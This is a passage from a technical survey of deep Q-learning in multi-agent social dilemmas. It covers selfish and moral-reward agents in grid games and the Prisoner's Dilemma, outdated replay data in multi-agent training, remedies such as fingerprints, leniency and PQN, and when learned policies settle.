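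Non-linear scores are also more sensitive to the overestimation common in Q-learning. Adding the same error to every action's value leaves the ranking under a weighted sum unchanged. Vamplew and colleagues added such errors to the values of ten policies for a submarine that trades treasure against time. A thresholded rule gave wrong results even at the smallest errors they tried. In one case, with a limit of 13 time steps, a policy that took 14 rose from eighth place to first because the error made it appear to meet the limit. If the threshold were an ethical standard, the same error would make a policy that narrowly violates it look acceptable.

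## How do deep Q-learners behave in social dilemmas, with and without a moral reward?

We can calculate which policy a reward favours, but not whether several DQNs will find it while they adapt to one another. Researchers have studied this question mostly in small grid games and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Selfish agents are the baseline, and they do not always defect.

### Selfish agents in two grid games

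In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent DQN agents in two games whose rewards included no social term.

In Gathering, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set delay. Agents can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hitting another agent earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to keep the apples for itself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that radius.

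In Gathering, agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in the 40 million training steps, and later changes in the rate of firing were almost always increases. In Wolfpack, a larger bonus for joint captures and a larger radius led to more joint hunting. The wolves cooperated either by meeting first and then hunting together, or by one finding the prey and waiting for the other.

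Leibo and colleagues then paired aggressive policies with peaceful ones and recorded the payoffs. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one did worse than an aggressive agent facing another aggressive one, because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other and each gets some time alone with the apples. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, games of Chicken and Stag Hunts, depending on the settings.

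They also changed the learners themselves:

| Change to both agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More firing | More lone hunting |
| Replay buffer of 1,000,000 transitions instead of 100,000 | Less firing | Less lone hunting |
| Larger network | More firing | Less lone hunting |

A higher discount factor can make agents more aggressive in Gathering, because firing means giving up apples now to collect more later. In repeated games, by contrast, patience usually helps cooperation. Suppose that an agent that stops to aim misses one apple now but gains two extra apples 50 steps later. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the two later apples have a discounted value of 1.21, which is more than the one apple missed, so the agent does better by firing. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, their discounted value is only 0.01. When apples were very plentiful, even far-sighted agents did not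 learn to fire, because one agent could not have collected all the apples.

A larger buffer gives an agent more experience of the other agent's behaviour. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this helped agents in Gathering learn to dodge more than it helped them learn to aim, and that it helped wolves learn to coordinate.

Network size had opposite effects on cooperation in the two games. The larger network made agents hit rivals more often in the apple game and hunt together more often in the hunting game. Both behaviours are harder to learn than the alternatives, picking apples and hunting alone. The same change in the learner can therefore have opposite effects in two games with the same kind of payoff table. Learning difficulty also matters for social rewards, because an agent that has never managed a joint hunt has no experience of its value, even when the social weight is large enough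 to make cooperation the more valuable policy.

### When agents can choose their partners

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating takes no skill, since it is one of two available moves. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) found that selfish agents can learn to cooperate if they can choose whom to play.

In each episode, every agent picks a partner, who can't refuse, and the two play one round with the payoffs shown earlier. An agent sees only the last move each other agent made. It has one network for choosing partners and another for playing, and both learn from the game payoff alone.

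With random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, the 14 runs typically went through four phases:

1. The agents have not yet learned to choose partners well, so nearly all of them learn to defect.
2. From about episode 2,500, they pick partners who cooperated last time and exploit them.
3. From about episode 5,000, more agents learn to defect against partners who have just defected. Exploitation falls and mutual cooperation grows.
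4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games end in mutual cooperation, and most agents play tit-for-tat.

Partner choice helps because cooperators play more games, and no game gives a reward below 0. An agent that exploits a cooperator and isn't picked by anyone else earns 4 in that episode, while an agent that cooperates with its chosen partner and with one other agent that picked it earns 6. Retaliation also makes defection less valuable within the games. If every partner plays tit-for-tat and $\gamma$ is 0.99, cooperating forever has a discounted return of 300. Defecting forever has a return of 103, from a reward of 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round.

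In the third phase, unconditional cooperators earned the most, ahead of the agents that retaliated. An agent that punishes a defector gets a defection on its record, which leads others to avoid it. Punishers therefore earn less by enforcing a norm that protects everyone.

The agents cooperated most with a moderate amount of exploration. More random moves took them through the phases faster but left them less cooperative at the end, and with too few they did not reach the cooperative phase even in twice as many episodes. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) formally analyzes how partner choice changes the rewards, though for policy-gradient learners.

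Selfish learners can also cooperate when they cannot choose their partners. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning in self-play can converge to the Pavlov strategy, and reports similar behaviour in deep Q-learning. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. A group that cooperates under a moral reward might therefore have cooperated without it, so an experiment needs selfish agents in the same setting for comparison.

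### Neighbours and identities

In many systems, agents meet only their neighbours. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 selfish DQN agents on graphs. Each agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours and saw only the opponent's last move. They generated 100 graphs for each of three kinds and trained the agents for 100,000 rounds on each graph.

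Mutual defection was more common where the average path between two agents was short. On purely random graphs with an average path of less than 2.5 links, it accounted for more than 80% of games in every run but one. On graphs with a few highly connected hubs and an average path of more than 3 links, it never exceeded 60%.

Son and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy several times in a row, so its next partner is less likely to be one that would return its cooperation. This has much the same effect as lowering the discount factor $\gamma$, and with their payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is best only if $\gamma$ is above 0.2. The second reason is that short paths between agents let defection spread to the whole group in fewer steps. As evidence, they randomly rewired graphs to shorten the paths without changing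 the number of links, and mutual defection still rose. But rewiring also breaks up clusters of agents that share neighbours, so path length may not be the only cause.

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) also found that the layout matters. Their design was different, with 900 agents sharing a single neural network trained with Double DQN targets. A square grid supported cooperation, while random networks with the same average number of neighbours did not. Cooperation collapsed as exploration increased, most severely when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. Splitting the agents into ten groups, each with its own neural network, reduced the problem. Giving each agent information about training progress and the level of exploration as extra inputs delayed the collapse.

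In another experiment, Son and colleagues let agents choose any of the other 31 as a partner. The agents used soft actor-critic, a policy-gradient method, to learn which partner to choose, but still played with a DQN. In some runs, the networks' input included the partner's identity. When agents knew who their partner was but saw only its last move, fewer than 30% of games ended in mutual cooperation. When agents saw the last five or ten moves, the figure rose above 50%, and knowing the partner's identity no longer made a significant difference.

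Their explanation is that identity gives defectors the easier learning task. Other agents rarely pick a defector, so it plays mainly with the partner it has chosen and only needs to learn that exploiting this one agent is rewarded. Many agents pick a cooperator, so it must learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. Without identities, it can learn one rule for all of them, "defect against those who have just defected". A longer history makes that rule useful again.

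When identities were hidden, cooperation developed more slowly with longer histories. It peaked at around 100,000 rounds, whereas with a one-move history it spread within the first 50,000. A defector that sees ten moves can single out unconditional cooperators to exploit, because a tit-for-tat player's record contains some defections.

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) found similarly mixed effects of showing reputations to DQN agents that could choose partners and punish one another. Showing agents their own and their partner's reputation during the game helped cooperation when third parties punished, but not when the players punished each other directly. Adding reputations to the input for the punishment decision reduced cooperation in both cases. Many social rewards require agents to observe more about one another, and these results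 suggest that the extra information can itself change how much a group cooperates.

### Moral rewards in pairs of agents

In a 2023 study, Tennant and colleagues tested moral rewards with tabular Q-learners. They paired six types of agent: selfish, utilitarian (which learns from the sum of payoffs), norm-following, equality-seeking, kind, and a mixture of equality and kindness. Each pair played 100 runs of 10,000 rounds. The agents began by choosing every move at random, and their exploration rate fell steadily to zero.

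In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the utilitarian, norm-following, kind and mixed agents always cooperated with one another, and the selfish agent exploited all four in every run. The utilitarian agent cooperates even with a defector because its reward is the two players' combined payoff, which with the 2023 payoffs is 5 if it cooperates and 4 if it defects.

The norm-follower's behavior is harder to explain, because its reward allows it to defect against a defector. It defected in half the runs against a fixed opponent that always defected, but cooperated in every run against a selfish opponent that was still learning. The two moves have equal correct Q-values in this situation, so the difference must come from the learning process.

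The equality-seeker protected itself better, always ending in mutual defection with the selfish agent. But it also ended in mutual defection with another equality-seeker in half the runs, and it exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. The exploitation resulted from slow learning and disappeared when Tennant and colleagues extended training to 50,000 rounds. Learning may have been slow because cooperating and defecting both bring an average equality score of 0.7 while the partner still moves at random. The agent has no reason to prefer either move until its partner becomes predictable, and by then it is exploring much less.

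Selfish agents had the same difficulty in the stag hunt. They abandoned a cooperative partner in up to 43% of runs, even though this earned a reward of 4 and hunting together earned 5. Against a random partner, both choices earn 3 on average, so early experience did not favor either one. Selfish agents that faced a fixed cooperator learned to cooperate every time.

Too little exploration was worse. When agents explored at a constant 5%, pairs of utilitarian agents ended in each of the four possible outcomes in about a quarter of runs, while norm-following and kind pairs still learned to cooperate. All value estimates started at 0, and a utilitarian agent's rewards are always positive, so whichever move it tried first soon looked better than the one it hadn't tried. A kind agent is less likely to get stuck because defecting never earns it anything. A norm-follower is penalized for defecting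 against a cooperator, which makes cooperating look better even if it hasn't tried it.

### Sixteen agents with nine kinds of reward

For their 2024 study, Tennant and colleagues replaced the tables with DQNs and the pairs with a population of 16 that could choose partners. They used the selfish reward, the four moral rewards described earlier, and four anti-social opposites:

- **Anti-utilitarian:** minus the sum of payoffs.
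- **Malicious:** 5 for defecting against an agent that cooperated last time.
- **Inequality-seeking:** 1 minus the equality score.
- **Aggressive:** 5 for every defection.

Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. Training lasted 30,000 episodes, with 20 runs per population. Every agent chose a partner once per episode, so each episode had 16 games.

Each agent's selection network took as input the last moves of the other 15 agents, and its playing network took only the partner's last move. Both networks had one hidden layer of 256 units, a learning rate of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99. Agents chose a random partner 10% of the time and a random move 5% of the time. They learned only from the latest episode and used no target network, as adding one had made no difference to stability in tests. The reward from a game also counted as the reward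 for choosing that partner.

| Majority type | Share of agents cooperating at the end | Most typical games |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | About 70% | Mutual cooperation |
| Kind | About 70% | Mutual cooperation |
| Norm-following | About 60% | Defectors exploit norm-followers |
| Equality-seeking | Below 60% | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection |
| Anti-utilitarian | Lowest of the nine | Mutual defection |

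The figure of 70% is high for this mix of agents. With a utilitarian or kind majority, 11 of the 16 agents are pro-social. If all 11 cooperated, the other five defected, and everyone played equally often, the figure would be 69%.

Utilitarian agents cooperate because doing so adds 2 to the total whatever the partner does. They learned this slowly, and cooperation in their population stayed around 60% for the first 10,000 episodes. Cooperation in the population with a kind majority reached 70% early, fell to about 60% around episode 9,000, and then recovered. The kind agents themselves defected increasingly often for a period. Tennant and colleagues connect this to an unstable phase in which defectors were more likely to be chosen as partners. But a kind agent's bonus doesn't depend on its partners, so cooperating was the better move throughout. Another possible cause is estimation error,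 which could easily reverse the small difference between a kind agent's two Q-values noted earlier.

Norm-followers learned to cooperate fastest of the pro-social agents, and anti-utilitarians learned to defect faster than utilitarians learned to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the payoffs for defection explain why anti-utilitarians learned faster than utilitarians. However, the two rewards are exact opposites, so the better move's reward is 2 higher in both cases.

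The sign of the rewards may matter more. Norm-followers and anti-utilitarians never receive a positive reward. If a network's estimates start near 0, a negative reward soon makes a move look worse than the alternative, so the agent tries the other move. A positive reward instead reinforces whichever move the agent tried first. Kind and aggressive agents, which both receive positive bonuses, often made the wrong move at first. This explanation fits the 2023 results for low exploration, but neither study tested it directly.

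### How norm-followers came to choose their exploiters

The norm-following population had as many pro-social agents as the utilitarian and kind populations, and its norm-followers cooperated almost all the time. Its overall cooperation was lower because the norm-followers mostly chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which then defected against them.

A norm-follower makes 5% of its moves at random, and half of those are defections, so even a fully trained one defects in 2.5% of games. If its partner previously cooperated, the penalty of 5 lowers its reward by an average of 0.125 per game. If its partner previously defected, there is no penalty. The reward excludes the game payoff, so the selection network can learn only from this small difference, which favours choosing defectors.

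Partner choice therefore had the opposite effect to the one Anastassacos and colleagues found. Their selfish agents avoided defectors because playing with them gave low payoffs. Here, norm-followers chose defectors, and no agent had a reason to punish the exploitation. Norm-followers had the lowest game payoff of the nine types, while the anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents earned especially high payoffs in this population. Anti-utilitarians preferred aggressive agents to norm-followers as partners, because mutual defection produces a total payoff of only 2, compared with 4 for exploiting a norm-follower.

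The norm-followers earned high moral reward in many populations, particularly among other norm-followers. A designer who tracked only this reward would have concluded that training had gone well.

Keeping the game payoff in the reward would probably remove the problem. A norm-follower with a 2.5% chance of defecting by accident would earn about 2.9 from the game after penalties if a previous cooperator cooperates again, but at most 1 against a defector. The selection network would then be strongly rewarded for choosing cooperators. Tennant and colleagues suggest combining moral and selfish rewards in future work, but did not test this combination.

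Another remedy is to make cooperation depend on the partner's behaviour. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies this problem for agents that observe only their own reward. Such an agent has to sustain cooperation, resist exploitation, and induce cooperation from a partner that would otherwise defect. The paper also describes earlier work by Lerer and Peysakhovich, whose agents learned a cooperative policy and a defecting policy and switched between them based on the other player's behaviour.

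### Equality-seekers and the selfish agent

Equality-seekers never became full cooperators, even when they were the majority of the population. Their reward favours matching the partner's move, so a group of them can settle on either cooperation or defection. In these runs they cooperated about 40% of the time. The average equality score in that population stayed below 0.7, so unequal games remained common even there.

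Selfish agents learned to defect most of the time in nearly every population. The equality-seeking population had the most influence on its single selfish agent, which cooperated close to 40% of the time and kept this up for longer than in any other population. Among utilitarians, the selfish agent cooperated at first, but its cooperation rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training.

Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality-seekers' own cooperation rate of about 40%. That can't be the whole explanation, because utilitarians cooperated far more and had less effect. The effect probably depends on whether the partner's cooperation responds to the selfish agent's behaviour. A trained utilitarian cooperates with everyone, so the selfish agent gets 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, and defecting doesn't make that partner less likely to cooperate later. An equality-seeker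 tries to match the move it expects. If it expects its partner to repeat the last move, it will tend to copy that move. This resembles tit-for-tat, against which cooperating earns more in the long run. Confirming this explanation would require knowing how often equality-seekers cooperated after each kind of move, but the published results give only their overall rate.

### From a matrix game to a harvest

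The population study shows that the effect of a moral reward can depend heavily on the other agents, and that rewarding agents for following a norm can lead them to seek out those who exploit them. The size of these effects is less certain outside this game. Every population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type, so the results can't show how many norm-followers exploiters need to prosper. Agents also saw only one move of history, so they couldn't distinguish a habitual defector from an agent that had just punished somebody. Son and colleagues found that changing the length of the history could nearly double mutual cooperation when identities were known.

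The matrix game also leaves out the difficulty that Leibo and colleagues identified, which is working out how to cooperate. Woodgate and colleagues tested a moral reward, in the form of a fairness term, in a berry-harvesting game that includes this difficulty. In one version, tall agents could reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent had its own plot, and some plots grew more berries than others. To help another agent, a DQN agent had to find a berry, keep it and throw it to the agent that needed it. In both versions, the fairness term helped the worst-off agent, raised total welfare and reduced inequality.

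However, all four agents in those groups had the same fairness term, so there was no one to exploit them. The guilt-prone A3C agents described earlier faced exploitation in mixed groups, so exploitation is not limited to the Prisoner's Dilemma or to deep Q-learning.

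## Why does stored experience mislead agents whose partners are learning?

Stored experience can mislead an agent because it records how a partner behaved at the time, and the partner may have learned to behave differently since. Old frames of an Atari game stay useful because the game's rules never change. The original Atari DQN trained on its most recent million frames, while the DQN agents that Tennant and colleagues gave moral rewards learned only from the latest episode.

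### A partner who has changed

Q-learning is off-policy, so an agent can learn from data that its own earlier policy produced. This doesn't help with changes in the other agents. The buffer stores the agent's own action, but its partners' actions appear only through their effect on the reward and the next state. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the Q-value in a way that makes this visible. If the agent takes action $a$ and the others take actions $b$, then

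$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{b} \pi(b\mid s)\Big[r(s,a,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\pi(b\mid s)$ is the probability that the others choose $b$, and $P$ is the probability of each next state. The others' policy multiplies both the reward and the future value, so both go out of date when that policy changes.

Suppose an agent fills its buffer while its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates 80% of the time. The partner then learns to cooperate only 20% of the time, but the agent keeps training on the old data. The table gives the average reward for one round, using the payoffs from earlier sections. "Guilt" is inequity aversion with a guilt coefficient of 0.5 and no envy.

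| Reward | Old data: cooperate | Old data: defect | Now: cooperate | Now: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Sum of payoffs | 5.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Guilt | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Equality score | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With the game payoff, the old data overstate the value of both actions by 1.8, but defecting is still ahead by 1, so the agent chooses correctly in this game. It would choose wrongly if it could pick its partner, because it would expect 3.4 from defecting against this one and pass over a partner who cooperates half the time and would yield 2.5. With guilt or the equality score, the old data make the wrong action look better, because the best action under these rewards depends on what the partner does.

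New data replace the old only gradually. If the guilt-prone agent's own mix of actions stays the same, its data favour cooperating until half the buffer was collected after the change. With a million stored transitions and one new transition per step, that takes 500,000 steps. During that time, the agent gets a game payoff of 0.6 each round it cooperates, when defecting would give it 1.6.

Even a selfish agent can rank the actions wrongly if its own behaviour has changed too. Suppose half the buffer comes from each period, and the agent cooperated in 90% of the early rounds and 10% of the late ones. Its stored cooperation comes mostly from the early period, when the partner was generous, and earned 2.22 on average, while its stored defection comes mostly from the late period and earned 1.78. Cooperating therefore has the higher average in the pooled data, even though defecting earned 1 more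 in both periods. An agent that acts on these averages may go back to cooperating, which is one way policies can cycle.

### Social terms go out of date too

A social reward term can make an agent's data depend on a neighbour who has no effect on its own task. For example, an agent might be able to eat an apple for a reward of 1, or leave it so that the patch grows two apples for a neighbour. The reward for eating is 1 whatever the neighbour does, so a selfish agent's data stay accurate. If the agent also values the neighbour's reward, with a social weight of 1, leaving the apple is worth 1.6 when the neighbour harvests the patch 80% of the time. If the neighbour later learns to forage elsewhere and returns only 20% of the time, that value falls to 0.4. The buffer still contains the apples that the neighbour collected under its old policy, so an agent trained on them will keep leaving apples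 even though eating them is now worth more.

A partner's learning affects some social reward terms much less. A stored kindness bonus stays correct however the partner has changed. A stored norm penalty does too, because the state includes the partner's previous move. The record of which state tends to follow can still become outdated.

Stored rewards also go out of date when the designer changes the social weight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, raising the weight on the partner's payoff from 0.1 to 1 makes cooperating the better choice. If the buffer holds only total rewards computed with the old weight, the network keeps learning to defect after the change.

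The remedy is to store the task reward $r_T$ and the social term $r_S$ separately, and to compute $r_T + w\,r_S$ with the current weight whenever the program samples a transition. This adds one number per transition. If the designer might also change the formula for $r_S$, the buffer should hold every agent's task reward and any running totals that the formula uses. The program should store these numbers before clipping them, since it can't recover them afterwards.

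Recombining the parts corrects the reward at once, but the network's estimates of future reward take longer to adjust. Suppose the partner always cooperates and $\gamma$ is 0.99. At a weight of 0.1, the agent's best policy is to defect, which has a value of 400. After the weight rises to 1, the best policy is to cooperate, which earns a total of 6 per round and has a value of 600. The first new target for cooperating is only $6 + 0.99 \times 400 = 402$, because the 400 still comes from a network trained at the old weight. Recombination also doesn't help when the partner has changed, because the stored $r_S$ is still what the partner earned under its old policy.

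### Short buffers, importance weights and fingerprints

The simplest way to avoid outdated data is to store less experience. A short buffer quickly discards data from a partner's old policy, but it also discards rare successes, and each transition is used in fewer updates. A short buffer is also not always better for cooperation. Leibo and colleagues' agents fired less and hunted together more with a buffer ten times as long.

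Another option is to keep old data but choose from it more carefully. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) sets each transition's priority partly by how far the environment has changed, and reports an 11.54% improvement over earlier replay methods on four simulated robot tasks. Those tests changed the environment itself and had no learning partners.

Foerster and colleagues proposed two ways to keep a long buffer. One uses *importance weights*. The program records how likely the partners' actions were when it stored a transition. When it samples that transition, it multiplies the training loss by

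$$\frac{\text{probability of the partners' actions now}}{\text{probability of the partners' actions then}}$$

In the example above, a stored round in which the partner cooperated gets a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, and one in which it defected gets $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The weighted average for cooperating is then $0.8 \times 0.25 \times 3 = 0.6$, the correct current value. The same calculation corrects every row of the table.

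The method requires the partners' past and present policies, which a designer has only when training the whole group. The weights can also vary widely. In this example, a stored defection counts 16 times as much as a stored cooperation, and with several partners the ratios multiply. Foerster and colleagues therefore limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2. In the example, that limit would produce estimates of 1.0 for cooperating and 2.0 for defecting, which fall between the outdated values and the correct ones.

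Their other method adds a *fingerprint* to the network's input: the training iteration number and the exploration rate $\epsilon$ when the experience was collected. The network can then learn separate values for the same partner early and late in training, instead of averaging them. This doesn't require knowing the partners' policies. But a fingerprint only records when the data was collected, so it helps as long as that is a good guide to how the partners behaved. Once the policies stop changing, the network also has to learn that many different fingerprints go with the same value.

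Foerster and colleagues tested both methods in StarCraft, a strategy video game, with teams of three and five marines. Each marine had its own agent, which saw only the nearby part of the map. The game's built-in AI controlled an equal number of enemies. All agents shared a reward for damage done, plus a final reward for the team's remaining health. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, with $\epsilon$ falling from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500. They tested feedforward networks, which use only the current observation, and recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

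Agents without any replay buffer did worst in every setting, although their data were never out of date. Foerster and colleagues explain that once exploration became rare, these networks fitted themselves too closely to their own greedy play and lost track of situations they seldom visited. Ordinary replay did better, outdated data and all. Fingerprints brought a large further improvement with feedforward networks, and in the five-marine battles they helped recurrent networks as well. Importance weights helped slightly, and only with feedforward networks. Using both methods together was no better than using fingerprints alone. (The survey by Papoudakis and colleagues credits the improvement to importance weights, but fingerprints accounted for most of it.)

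In the three-marine battles, neither method improved the recurrent networks, probably because their internal state already encoded the age of the data. Teammates moving at random, for example, indicate that an episode comes from early in training. A simple linear model could predict $\epsilon$ fairly well from the internal state of a recurrent network trained without fingerprints.

### Forgiving bad outcomes

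A bad outcome early in training may be due to a partner's exploration, which will later become rare. *Hysteretic* Q-learning therefore takes smaller steps when an outcome is worse than expected. If $\delta$ is the difference between the target and the current estimate, the update is

$$Q \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q + \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0\\ Q + \kappa\,\alpha\,\delta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

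with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. This can solve the stag hunt described at the start, in which agents that first met a random partner learned to hunt hare. If a partner cooperates with probability $q$, the estimates settle on average where they would for an ordinary learner whose partner cooperated with probability $q/(q+\kappa(1-q))$. With $\kappa = 0.2$, a partner that hunts stag half the time counts as one that does so five times in six. The stag is then worth 3.5 to the agent, more than the 3 it gets for a hare.

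The same optimism is risky when the partner is defecting on purpose rather than exploring. The guilt-prone agent from the table should defect against a partner that cooperates 20% of the time. With $\kappa = 0.2$, however, it learns as if the partner cooperated 56% of the time. It values cooperating at 1.67 and defecting at 1.56, when the true values are 0.6 and 1.2. It therefore keeps cooperating and continues to be exploited.

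*Lenient* learning makes the optimism temporary. Each pair of state and action has a temperature $T$, which starts high and falls as the agent gains experience of that pair. The agent ignores a downward update with probability

$$l = 1 - e^{-K T}$$

where $K$ is a constant. With $K = 2$, it ignores 86% of downward updates at a temperature of 1, but only 18% at a temperature of 0.1. Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues (2017), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought this to DQNs by storing $l$ in the replay buffer with each transition. A bad outcome from the exploratory phase then remains easy to ignore, while a later one counts almost in full.

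They tested it on two agents that had to carry an object through a grid world. The object moved only if both agents chose the same direction, and they were rewarded only on delivery. Agents that act at random choose the same action just 20% of the time, so a delivery could take thousands of steps. This ruled out a short buffer. Ordinary Double DQN agents failed to coordinate in many runs, while lenient agents and hysteretic agents with a suitable $\kappa$ came within a few steps of the shortest route.

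A harder version had two places to deliver the object. One always gave a reward of 0.8. The other gave 1 in 60% of cases and 0.4 in the rest, an average of 0.76. An agent that ignores low rewards too readily will prefer the second place despite its lower average. The table shows how many of each method's 40 runs ended at the better place.

| Method | Runs that found the better place |
|---|---|
| Hysteretic, $\kappa = 0.7$ | 42.5% |
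| Hysteretic, with less optimism near the end of an episode | 77.5% |
| Lenient, epsilon-greedy exploration | 75% |
| Lenient, exploration based on temperature | Up to 100% |

*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) remarks that hysteretic learners tend to drift towards worse policies when random rewards mislead them, which fits the hysteretic result. Lenient agents did better but needed careful tuning. The last adjustment raised their success rate from 97.5% to 100% but added almost 1.7 million steps to the average run. In preliminary trials with prioritised replay, the lenient agents consistently chose the worse place.

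*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related method, likelihood Q-learning. The agent learns how likely each possible return is, and makes smaller updates for unlikely returns than for likely ones because a partner's exploration may have caused the unlikely ones.

### Training without a replay buffer

Replay buffers help stabilise training, so removing one requires another source of stability. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, the parallelised Q-network (PQN), that needs neither a large buffer nor a target network. PQN runs many copies of the environment at once. In one test, 128 copies ran for 128 steps each, and the network trained on this batch for four passes before the program discarded it. Many simultaneous games, all played with the current policies, provide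 the variety that an ordinary DQN gets from old data.

Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network on a standard scale, provides much of the stability that a target network provides. Gallici and colleagues proved that combining it with a penalty on large network weights makes this kind of learning converge if the network is wide enough. The proof assumes a single Markov decision process, so it doesn't extend to a group of learners.

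For games with several agents, the PQN paper combines PQN with value decomposition (VDN), which trains the sum of the agents' Q-values to predict a shared team reward. It compares this combination with VDN using a replay buffer; QMIX, which also uses a buffer but combines the agents' values more flexibly; and versions of PPO, including MAPPO, which gives the agents a common value estimate during training.

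- **Smax, a fast imitation of StarCraft battles:** PQN beat QMIX and MAPPO. It learned to coordinate in the hardest battles in about ten minutes, compared with an hour for QMIX.
- **Overcooked, a game about sharing a kitchen:** PQN beat PPO and the version of VDN with a buffer.
- **Hanabi, a cooperative card game:** PQN averaged 24 points out of 25 and needed much less experience than MAPPO.

These results don't show how much of the gain came from avoiding outdated data, because in Overcooked PQN differed from the older VDN in its normalisation and target computation as well as in having no buffer. The one experiment that added a standard buffer to PQN used Craftax, a single-player game. The buffer made training about six times slower but left the final performance unchanged. Gallici and colleagues argue for dropping the buffer in multi-agent games mainly to save memory, since storing every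 agent's observations can take hundreds of gigabytes.

The speed advantage also depends on the game. In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) trained six methods for about 250 million steps in combat between teams of five. PQN with VDN and QMIX with a replay buffer both finished ranked above three scripted opponents, but PQN took 6.9 hours to train and QMIX took 5.5. They also had the learner play a fifth of its training games against recent saved copies of itself. Experience of an abandoned policy is useful if the agent may later meet another agent that still uses it.

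### Which remedies have researchers tried with social rewards?

DQNs can learn from moral rewards using only the latest episode, as Tennant and colleagues' agents did. The kind agents had little to gain from leaving out older episodes, though, because their stored bonuses would never have gone out of date.

The tests of importance weights, fingerprints, leniency and PQN described here all used a shared team reward, which is equivalent to giving every agent the sum of payoffs, or a social weight of 1. No agent could therefore profit from exploiting the others. These tests provide little evidence about how the methods would perform with smaller weights, with rewards based on guilt or equality, or in groups with a selfish member. Leniency is the most doubtful in these settings because it relies on the partner's bad moves being mistakes.

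There is some evidence on fingerprints from a social dilemma. Weng and Lee gave their 900 agents training progress and the level of exploration as inputs, which is essentially a fingerprint. These inputs delayed the collapse of cooperation but did not prevent it. However, those agents learned from the game payoff alone. PQN would be easy to try next, because *SocialJax* (2025) provides a suite of social dilemmas for testing multi-agent learners. Its published baselines include PPO with either individual or common rewards, but not DQN or PQN.

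## When do the learned policies settle?

Agents that train on up-to-date data can still keep changing what they do. Whether a group has settled depends on what has to stay the same:

- The Q-values may stop changing.
- The greedy policy may stop changing. The same action then keeps the highest Q-value in each state, even if the values still move.
- The behaviour may survive continued exploration, so that the group returns to the same pattern after agents make random moves and learn from them.

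Suppose two selfish agents without memory play the Prisoner's Dilemma, make 10% of their moves at random and learn at a constant rate. Both soon learn to defect. Their Q-values keep changing, because the other agent sometimes cooperates at random and a defector then earns 4 instead of 1. The greedy policy seldom changes, since defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does.

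Many experiments lower exploration to zero during training, as Tennant and colleagues did in their tabular study. The policies may then stop changing only because the agents no longer try other actions. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, argue that deployed systems will probably have to keep exploring, because conditions and other agents change. For such systems, what matters most is whether the learned policies last while the agents keep exploring.

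### Why greedy choices are abrupt

A greedy agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, however small the margin, so a tiny change can reverse its behaviour. Suppose cooperating has a value of 10.01 and defecting 10.00, and one update lowers the value of cooperating by 0.02. If the agent makes 5% of its moves at random, it goes from cooperating 97.5% of the time to 2.5%. Its partner's average payoff for cooperating falls from about 2.9 to 0.08.

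The change is much smaller under *Boltzmann* choice, which gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At a temperature of 1, the same update lowers the probability of cooperating from 50.25% to 49.75%. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the difference between two such policies in a state is at most a constant times the largest difference between their Q-values divided by the temperature. The drawback is that the agent keeps choosing worse actions some of the time.

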